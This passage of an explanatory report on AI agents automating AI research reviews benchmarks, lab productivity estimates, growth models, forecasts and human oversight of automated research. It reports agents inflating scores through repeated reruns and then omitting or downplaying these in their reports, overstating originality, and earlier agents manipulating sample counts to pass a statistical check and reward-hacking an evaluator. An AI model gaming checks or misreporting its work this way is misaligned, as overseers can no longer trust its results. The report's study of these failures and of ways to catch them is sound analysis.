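share of SDPO's gain = (agent's score − baseline score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline score)

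For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would get 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the better of the two agents, got that 15%. Sol gets 35% under a more generous assessment, but its method made training much slower, and the 15% comes from comparing methods after similar amounts of training time. Sol also seems to have improved performance by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

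Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a high score by chance. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and only for some measurements. Sol left them out of its report.

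The reports also made the methods sound more original than they were. They described the new mechanisms in detail, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything carefully, which reduces the benefit of using agents.

Prime Intellect made this kind of exaggeration much harder in the speedrun. To claim a record, an agent had to run its program eight times with seeds it couldn't change, and a checking program it couldn't edit accepted or rejected the average. Prime Intellect added these rules because models in earlier runs had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test. The clean results of the later runs are therefore weak evidence of how honestly the same agents would report on work that nobody had arranged to check.

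Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating SDPO, without mentioning where its method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In another test, Fable 5 was given the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble making a known idea work as well as coming up with it.

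InnovationEval is still a test of two models on one problem. Researchers may have tried many ideas before one became the SDPO paper, and they usually don't publish the failures. An ordinary researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. To find out, Epoch AI would need to give the same task and budget to researchers who hadn't read the paper.

### Training a whole model

PreTrainBench is closer to the job of building Flint. An agent gets 16 H100 chips for 24 hours and has to train a language model from scratch. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 35.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 34.7. A difference of only 0.9 points is not a good reason on its own to consider Gemini the better researcher.

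The project also includes reference models made by people, for comparison with the agents' scores. But a reference model is a fair test of its developers' skill only if they used about as much computing as the agents, because developers with 100 times as much could easily make a better model with a worse method. Sixteen chips running for 24 hours provide 384 chip-hours. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, that is about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations, enough to train a dense model with one billion parameters on about 92 billion tokens.

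An objection to PreTrainBench is that it may reward agents for reusing known recipes. Researchers have published many detailed accounts of how to train small language models, and an agent with only one day has good reason to follow one. It could choose a standard design, a tested optimizer and a well-known training dataset, and spend most of its time keeping the run from crashing. That would be valuable engineering, and it is what most companies would want from an agent on a deadline, but it wouldn't show that the agent could improve on the recipe.

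Faisal (2026), in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab*, reports on a similar test called Mini-Frontier-Lab, which researchers from Meta and four universities released on 6 December 2026. The test divides the work of a language-model laboratory into 29 tasks, each taking 3 to 14 hours on eight chips. Eight agents each tried every task twice. Claude Fable 5.2 met the standard set by human experts in two of its 58 attempts, or 3.4%, and no other agent did so more than once.

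The same agents did much better when measured on partial progress. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra closed 43.7% of the gap between the starting point and the expert standard, and Fable 5.2 closed 40.4%. The agents could usually improve a training program, but rarely to an expert's level. The 3.4% success rate is also very uncertain, because two successes in 58 attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 12%.

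In a longer challenge, agents had about 54 hours to train a chat model from random weights. Five of the seven that tried produced a working model, with between 970 million and 2.14 billion parameters. All five models scored zero on a test of how well they worked as agents. Recursive's model has 40 billion parameters and can repair real software projects, so the challenge was only a modest version of the work needed to build it.

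### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. They took the main research questions from two papers that weren't public yet, so the agent couldn't look up the answers, and asked it to write a paper on each. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

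The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each paper, plus computing for experiments. It did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agent had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but it tested them on small datasets it put together by hand or generated, then presented the weak negative results as important findings.

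It also gave up too early. For both papers, the agent dropped its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. It spent less than half of the $3,000. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agent mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

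Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the problem, but unsupported conclusions are a serious fault under any approach.

Other tests found similar weaknesses in newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

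Hong also found that the models preferred their own output over better work by people. This could be a serious problem for automated research, because an agent that judges its own experiments has to recognize when another approach is better. A numerical score removes much of the problem, since a loss of 3.27 is lower than 3.28 no matter who wrote the program.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on AI research skills, included a task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged the designs and didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update also found that models kept improving rapidly on tasks that a computer can check. On METR's original measure, the length of the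 tasks they could complete, defined as how long a task takes a person, had been doubling every four months.

### Why the results differ

The difference between optimization and invention explains most of these results. In optimization, someone has already chosen a goal and a way to measure progress, and the agent looks for changes that improve the measurement. In invention, the agent has to find a method that isn't a small variation on a known one, often without knowing whether such a method exists. The table compares three of the tests:

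| Test | Task | Chip-hours | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect's speedrun | Reduce the number of training steps | About 1,670 in Fable 5's run | 81.7% of the gap to the human record |
| Mini-Frontier-Lab | Improve parts of a laboratory's work | 24 to 112 per attempt | 43.7% of the gap to the expert standard, on average |
| InnovationEval | Invent a post-training method | 3,000 | 15% of SDPO's gain |

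The percentages are not directly comparable because each test measures a different gap. A lack of computing power can't fully explain the agents' limited progress, since they had the most computing power in the test where they progressed least. A lack of general ability can't fully explain it either, since Fable 5 led the speedrun but failed InnovationEval.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. Each speedrun experiment took about 15 to 20 minutes, so Fable 5 could run 811. If one trial of a new post-training method took 50 GPU-hours, an agent in InnovationEval could run only 60. With so few trials, an agent that learns mainly by trying things would be at a great disadvantage and would have to choose its experiments much more carefully.

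Partial success also counts for more in optimization. The human speedrun record came from many small improvements, and an agent that found half of them could get about half the credit, whereas a new method may give no improvement until all its parts work. Fable 5.1's attempt to implement SDPO shows how easily an agent can abandon a good method before then, because a few failed experiments look much the same whether the idea is bad or the code has a bug.

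Agents can do very well when someone else has narrowed the problem down. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a test from the University of California, Berkeley. Its developers deleted the code for the main contribution of each of 48 published computer science papers and gave agents five hours to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the published code on 28 of the 48. The agents did not have to find a problem worth solving or work out which part of the program to change. The models may also have learned about some of the papers in training.

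*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports similar success with ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, including deception and flattery. AI agents proposed training methods and data to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making the model less capable. The best methods greatly reduced the bad behavior, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for. The agents did more than adjust a setting, but they could still use public benchmarks to measure their progress.

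A clear score makes progress possible for an agent but doesn't guarantee much of it. Intology, another AI company, gave agents about 2.7 days on a version of the NanoGPT contest, which also had a clear score. Prime Intellect notes that they recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. This may be because the models were older, the agents had less time or the improvements were harder to find.

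The two kinds of work also overlap, because optimization can lead to invention. People competing for a better score in the speedrun community found Muon, an optimizer now used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. The agents in these tests haven't yet produced anything comparable.

### Which kind of work Flint's innovations resemble

The work Recursive credits to the Eureka Machine looks mostly like optimization. For the kernels, the expert widths and the 4-bit output layer, an agent could measure or estimate what it was trying to improve, such as speed, accuracy or projected coding skill.

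The added distillation stage comes closest to being an invention, but it is a version of an established repair method. Similarly, agents in the speedrun built better programs from techniques already in the literature. Recursive's own June tests also had clear scores to improve.

The controlled tests therefore make Recursive's account of Flint more believable. Agents from several companies can now do this type of work, and FrontierCS 2 suggests they sometimes do it better than experts. The tests give much less reason to think the Eureka Machine could have decided on its own what kind of model to build, or found a fundamentally new way to train it. Recursive doesn't claim either in its announcement.

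However, none of these tests measured the Eureka Machine itself. It runs many lines of research at once and records what it learns, which might keep an agent from settling for its first idea. Recursive could test this by giving the system a problem like InnovationEval's, using a paper that its underlying models have never seen.

### What the tests leave out

Public tests use far less compute than the development of a full-size model. Flint's final training run alone took roughly 208,000 H100-hours, as estimated earlier, which is more than 500 times the compute allowed in PreTrainBench. An agent that excels at making hundreds of guesses that each take little compute might do poorly at that scale.

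The OpenRSI Index, a project led by groups at IBM, MIT and Amazon, is planning larger tests. Its proposed pretraining task would take 18,432 H100-hours per run, and its proposed post-training task would take 20,864. In the pretraining task, agents improve an optimizer for six models ranging from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters, which would help show whether the agents' improvements hold up as models grow. But the project plans to grade agents with fixed checking programs, so it will mainly provide better evidence about optimization.

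Real projects also last much longer than these tests. Fable 5's speedrun took less than nine days, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had six, while Recursive spent almost four months on Flint. In that time, an early mistake in the training data could spoil weeks of later work, and a competitor's better model might force the developers to change their plans. A nine-day test with a fixed goal can't measure how well an agent handles either problem.

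The tests' most important omission for judging Flint may be mixed teams of people and agents, since most tests forbid human help to measure the agent alone. A person who looked at the rejected NeurIPS-style papers after the first day could have told the agent to use better data and start again, which might have taken ten minutes and saved the next five days. An agent that fails without supervision can still be very useful to a researcher who knows when to step in.

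Mirendil organized its training project this way, with one researcher directing the agents. 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明*, reports that the company now expects computing, data and researchers' judgment will limit progress more than the supply of specialist staff will. This agrees with the tests, in which agents had plenty of engineering skill but often lacked judgment. However, it is the company's own assessment of a single project that had no comparison team.

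Bakouch said in his talk that before the 153 runs, Prime Intellect let two agents compete in the optimizer speedrun with access to papers and other people's entries. The agent using Claude Opus 4.8 kept stopping after nine or ten hours with a message that it couldn't improve the record, and Bakouch had to tell it to continue. When he restarted it, it built on the latest human entry and reached 2,930 steps, compared with the record of 2,990 at the time. In the later runs, without internet access, the same model got no lower than 3,018.

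The two experiments differed in several other ways, including how much computing the agents could use, so human help can't explain all of the difference in results. Laboratories' internal records include plenty of work done by people and AI together, but rarely a comparison group.

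## Whether AI-built models would make AI progress accelerate

AI that helps build AI can speed up progress, but progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Laboratories' own records suggest that AI has already made work at at least one laboratory noticeably faster. Nobody knows yet whether progress would keep accelerating, because AI research also gets harder as it advances and may run short of people's time or computer chips.

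### Laboratories' records of their own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

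These percentages cover only tasks that people chose to delegate, and those choices change. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If staff delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the increase may come from better choices about what to delegate.

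A failed attempt also costs time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the researcher has to start over whenever the agent fails. The average time per task is then:

- at 23% success: 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours
- at 46% success: 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours

With the agent, the researcher would work 1.07 times as fast in March and 1.4 times as fast in October. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than one might expect from the doubled success rate.

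OpenAI also records how long its agents run, which in October averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If an agent's workday were worth a person's, each researcher would do the work of nearly seven people. OpenAI's staff value the agents much less than that. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth a whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6).

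Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code. The share was only a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this "almost certainly" overstates the real productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their quality.

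The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much time it saves. Suppose an engineer used to spend a quarter of the week writing code and the rest planning, reviewing and meeting colleagues. If Claude now writes 80% of the code and that takes no human time, the engineer saves a fifth of the week and can do 1.25 times as much work.

### The limit set by the work that AI doesn't speed up

The same reasoning gives a general formula, which engineers call Amdahl's law:

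overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If 80% of the work goes ten times as fast, a 100-hour job takes 28 hours, 20 for the unchanged part and 8 for the rest, so the whole job is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the whole job could be at most 5 times as fast.

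| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once AI does its share of the work quickly, increasing that share speeds up the whole project more than making AI even faster. Raising the share from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the overall speed, even if AI gets no faster. A laboratory therefore gains little from an agent that writes code in seconds if people have to spend an hour checking it.

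Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude already reviews proposed changes, and Anthropic estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. They would have missed the rest, which is a good reason to keep human reviewers.

Anthropic has since published a figure closer to *p*. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their AI research and development AI does. The Rundown AI reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. The measure weights tasks by human working time, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

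If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead.

The formula assumes that a laboratory always needs the same mixture of tasks, which isn't quite true. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, tested this assumption against Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, they could finish only twice as much research and would write only twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much, so they must be using more code per piece of research than before.

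They may be running extra analyses that used to take too long to program, which would give the extra code some value. But Kwa says his colleagues also use AI to write barely useful software that nobody would have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing how a project's tasks depend on one another.

### How much faster the laboratories have become

Kwa's estimate uses a formula that lets people shift their time towards the work that AI has made easier:

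researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers produce eight times as much code and spend half their time coding, the researcher speed-up is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This can overstate the gain if AI writes longer code for the same job. In a 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Dividing 8 by 1.8 gives about 4.4 times as much useful code, which lowers the speed-up to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

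A laboratory also needs computing to test its researchers' ideas, so doubling its researchers' productivity doesn't double its progress. Kwa borrows a rough formula for this from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (computing)^0.45

If labor becomes 2.8 times as productive and computing stays the same, progress goes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. The exponents are informed guesses, but they make it possible to compare estimates that measure different things:

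| Evidence | Gain in researchers' productivity | Gain in the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff's choice between agents and colleagues | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's formula, corrected for longer code | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Kwa's formula, uncorrected | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 | 2.1 |

The survey result is the least reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for the exact question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. People also judge their own speed badly. METR once found that experienced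 programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, although they were using the weaker tools of early 2025.

METR has since tried to measure the speed of progress directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and examining internal data. They used an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

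Other things besides AI could have caused this, such as more chips or more staff. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A simple calculation then gives a speed-up from AI of:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7

This is close to Kwa's uncorrected estimate, and it is better evidence because it is based on how good the models became rather than how busy the staff were. But the 80% is METR's judgment, since METR couldn't compare Anthropic with the same company working without AI. When METR included other developers' models, the growth rate was 1.4 times the earlier one instead of 1.9 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its guess. And the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which agents also handle best in controlled tests.

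AI is therefore probably making at least one leading laboratory between a third faster and twice as fast. That alone doesn't mean progress will keep accelerating. A laboratory that works 1.7 times as fast from now on will do 17 years' work in ten years, but it will be no faster in the tenth year than in the first. Progress will keep accelerating only if the results of the faster research raise that 1.7 to 2, then 3.

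### When better software speeds up its own improvement

Economists have a standard model of growth that comes from research, and it can show when this would happen. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured so that *A* doubles when a new method gets the same result from half the computing. Let *E* be the amount of research effort. The model is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The constant *c* sets the scale. The argument then goes as follows:

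1. More effort brings faster growth, but λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes growth 1.5 times as fast.
2. Each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so further growth gets harder. If β is 0.5, doubling *A* makes growth 1.4 times as slow for the same effort.
3. When people do all the research, effort grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Growth slows down unless hiring keeps up with the rising difficulty.
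4. When AI does the research, better software also supplies more effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. If *E* grows in proportion to *A*, we can replace *E* with *A* in the formula.

The growth rate is then *c* × *A*^(λ − β). As the software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers often write this as a ratio, *r* = λ ÷ β, with 1 as the dividing line.

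The following table shows what happens if the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months and β is 0.5:

| λ | *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 12.9 months | 13.8 months | 22.4 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 11.2 months | 10.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days |

With *r* at 2, ten doublings would take less than three and a half years and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With *r* at 1.2, progress would also accelerate, but so gradually that it would be hard to notice for the first few years. With *r* at 0.8, progress would slow down, but the software would still become about a thousand times as efficient within 15 years.

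Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, put it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8. Researchers make such estimates by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in research effort, which is hard to measure. A laboratory may have hired many more people in a year when its progress came mostly from new chips. The value of *r* could also change as the easy ideas run out. The evidence so far isn't enough to determine whether progress at a fully automated laboratory would speed up or slow down.

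Step 4 also assumes that AI does nearly all the research. If people still do a fifth of it at their old speed and the mix of tasks stays the same, research can't go more than five times as fast, and better software adds less and less to the research effort as that limit gets closer. Progress could therefore speed up for a while as AI takes over more tasks, level off when a few remain that only people can do, and speed up again if AI learns to do those.

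### The shortage of computing for experiments

A common objection to the growth model is that it includes research labor but leaves out computing power. A laboratory can run a thousand copies of an AI researcher, but testing a new training method requires training a model, and better software doesn't increase the number of chips. By Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much research labor with the same computing power makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. If labor and computing power can't replace each other at all, the extra labor soon adds nothing.

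Progress that would accelerate if labor and computing grew together can slow down if only labor grows. Suppose *r* would be 1.5 if both grew. Labor contributes 0.55 of the effect, so if it grows alone, *r* falls to 0.55 × 1.5, or about 0.83.

OpenAI's records suggest that computing power is scarce. According to its September report, new security rules restricted work on its model Astra in August, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly found other uses for the chips, and work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. A laboratory with chips to spare would not have filled the gap so fast. OpenAI also expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

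One reply is that better software lets each chip run more experiments. Anthropic gives every new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. If every doubling of *A* also doubled the number of experiments a laboratory could run, the computing part of the formula would grow along with the labor part, and *r* would return to 1.5.

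That is the most favorable case. Anthropic's test program was easy to improve. A skilled person can make it four times as fast in four to eight hours, whereas engineers have already tuned real training programs for years. Experiments also tend to grow. If a laboratory's main model becomes ten times as large, its researchers may need larger trial models to test whether a method will work on it, in which case the savings would go into larger experiments rather than more of them.

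Another reply is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in Prime Intellect's speedrun with fewer experiments. Skill at choosing and interpreting experiments can replace some computing, but agents often lack it. According to The Rundown AI, interviewees at OpenAI still criticized the agents' research judgment and said the ideas OpenAI had sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they also said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key ideas for training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

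Laboratories are also buying more chips. Kwa estimates that the growth is threefold per year, which by Greenblatt's formula makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (3^0.45) even if researchers become no more productive. METR's estimate implies a similar boost from AI. But the growth in chips depends on money, electricity and chip factories, and it could stop for reasons unrelated to the quality of the software.

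The shortage of computing power makes a very sudden acceleration less likely, because it limits how much better software can speed up research. It doesn't rule one out, since the two replies are partly right and nobody has measured how much computing power a highly skilled AI researcher would need.

### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", expects AI progress to accelerate quickly. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually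 all tasks before 2028.

This was a large change. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the forecasters, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the forecasters calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's own model, the chance of an effect this large by November had been less than 4%.

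They reached their dates in several ways:

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each gain on a benchmark index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
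| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree well, but they are not independent, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from figures about Anthropic. If AI's effect were 1.3 instead of 1.7, most of the dates would be later. METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration, including the part that AI didn't cause, were as low as 1.3. The full model also gives a later date when the forecasters require the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, because the speed-up then grows more slowly than in the model's typical run.

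These forecasts also extend trends from less than a year of data, because agents did very little of the work at Anthropic before 2026. The last tasks that people hand over may be much harder to automate than the first, and by Amdahl's law those last tasks limit the overall speed.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that such forecasts don't match real work inside the laboratories. He compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's internal data with the length projected from METR's benchmark results, which was 33 times as long. The original "AI 2027" scenario was off by a factor of 111, and the gaps for Google were about as large. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

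Naam's comparison is good evidence that a benchmark score doesn't show how long a job an agent can do at work, where instructions are vague and much depends on unwritten knowledge. It is weaker evidence against METR's figure of 1.7, which is based on how fast Anthropic's models improved. Both can be true if laboratories gain a lot by giving agents many short tasks while people still connect them into a project. But in that case, the remaining human work tightly limits any further speed-up.

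A broader panel expects AI progress to take much longer. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) when AI would outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

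The difference between the two groups' questions explains little of the gap, because AI that was better than top experts at virtually all tasks would also meet the panel's condition. The AI Futures Project thinks such AI is about as likely as not before 2028. Timing explains some of the gap, since the panel answered in April and May, months before METR's report. Most of the disagreement is probably about the growth model. Someone who expects *r* to be well above 1 and chips to be a minor obstacle will expect the last stages to go quickly, while someone who expects persistent bottlenecks will expect them to take decades longer.

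### What Flint and its successors could add

Flint has little bearing on these forecasts because it is a single generation of a small model. Measuring a rate of improvement requires at least two generations, and showing acceleration requires at least three, so that the second improvement can be compared with the first. Flint 1.1 doesn't count as a second generation because only its post-training is new.

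Flint gives a small example of how improvements get harder to find. Recursive can't repeat most of the estimated 2.3-fold speed-up from its new design, compression and kernels. Flint already runs at about two-thirds of the limit set by an M4 Pro's memory bandwidth, so even perfect kernels would make it only about 1.5 times as fast. Halving the bits per weight again would leave four possible values for each weight. To make Flint much faster, the Eureka Machine would have to find a different kind of improvement, such as a design that reads fewer weights per token or a way to write several tokens at once.

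Recursive could make its next models much more informative by publishing a few figures for each one:

- how many operations it takes to train a model that matches Flint on a fixed set of new coding tasks. A fall in this number is a direct measure of *A*.
- how many months the work took, counted from the end of the previous model
- how much computing went into experiments and into running the agents
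- how many hours people worked, and what share of the work AI led, as Anthropic now reports for itself

Faster progress at Recursive could come from more computing or staff rather than from better AI models. Suppose Flint's first successor takes eight months to develop and can match Flint with half as many training operations, and the second takes six months and needs a quarter as many as Flint. If Recursive had three times as much computing for the second, Greenblatt's formula suggests that the extra chips alone should have cut the eight months to about five (8 ÷ 3^0.45 = 4.9). Taking six would then mean that the research had become harder faster than the Eureka Machine had become better at it. If computing and staff had stayed the same, taking six months would be the first sign from Recursive that its models were speeding up their own improvement.

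## Human control over AI systems that build AI

People could lose control of AI development without any model escaping or disobeying, if automated systems make more and more of the choices that shape the next model. The argument for this worry has three premises:

1. People review a shrinking share of the choices that go into a model.
2. Flaws in one model can pass into the next.
3. When new models follow quickly, people have little time to notice a flaw before later models build on it.

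If all three hold, a laboratory could end up with a model whose behavior nobody chose or can trace to its cause. People directed the work on Flint, so the argument applies less to Flint than to Recursive's plan for a research process that improves with each model.

### Reviewing a smaller share of the work

People can't review work any faster as agents get cheaper. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a paper on this problem called *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In its model, the cost of automating work falls exponentially, while human biology limits how far the cost of checking it can fall. Suppose a researcher can review 50 changes a week. That covers half the work if agents make 100 changes, but only 5% if they make 1,000.

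People can also control quality by checking a random sample of changes. If 100 of the 1,000 changes share a flaw, a researcher who checks 50 at random is more than 99% likely to pick at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995). But if only one change is harmful, the chance of picking it is 5%. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch flaws that an agent repeats, but it is likely to miss a rare mistake or a single act of sabotage.

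For some kinds of research, a program can check every change. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) finds that automated research works best where people have already defined success and have a way to evaluate results. If so, agents are strongest where their work is easiest to check. An engineer can check one of Flint's kernels by running it alongside a slow, trusted kernel, comparing the outputs and timing both. This test works regardless of who wrote the new kernel or how many earlier versions failed.

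This is a good answer for kernels but a weaker one for training data, because a benchmark detects only the faults that someone thought to test for. Suppose agents found a data mixture that raised Flint's coding score by two points but also made the model more likely to write code that exposes passwords. Tests of whether the code works would detect the improvement but not the security flaw.

The check also has to stay reliable. *Beyond Fixed Representations* mentions the Red Queen machine, a system that changes its verifier along with the program it is improving. In June, Recursive had to keep strengthening its evaluator against reward hacks. If agents take over that job, people should review changes to the evaluator first, since a mistake there affects how every later experiment is judged.

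### How flaws can survive from one model to the next

Flint started from random weights, so it didn't inherit any from an older model. But an older model can still affect a new one by writing or selecting its training data, grading its answers, or writing the software that trains it. During compression, Flint's 16-bit version influenced the 4-bit version even more directly. The 4-bit version was trained to match the 16-bit version's probabilities, so it would have learned any unwanted behavior from that version along with the useful behavior.

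A recent bug shows how long a flaw in training software can go unnoticed. *Transformers Model Integration Contracts* (Ziadé, 2026) describes a change that developers made on 30 July to Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and training models. The change gave the T5 family of models a faster way to compute attention, but it also accidentally let a related model, UMT5, see later tokens. During training, UMT5 could therefore see the token it was supposed to predict. The software kept running normally, and the bug stayed in the library's main version for nearly two months, even though the library has more than 88,000 tests that run on CPUs and over 200,000 more that run daily on GPUs.

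The bug was easy to catch with the right test. When the developers later rechecked the affected versions, a small UMT5 model running on an ordinary processor flagged it in every one.

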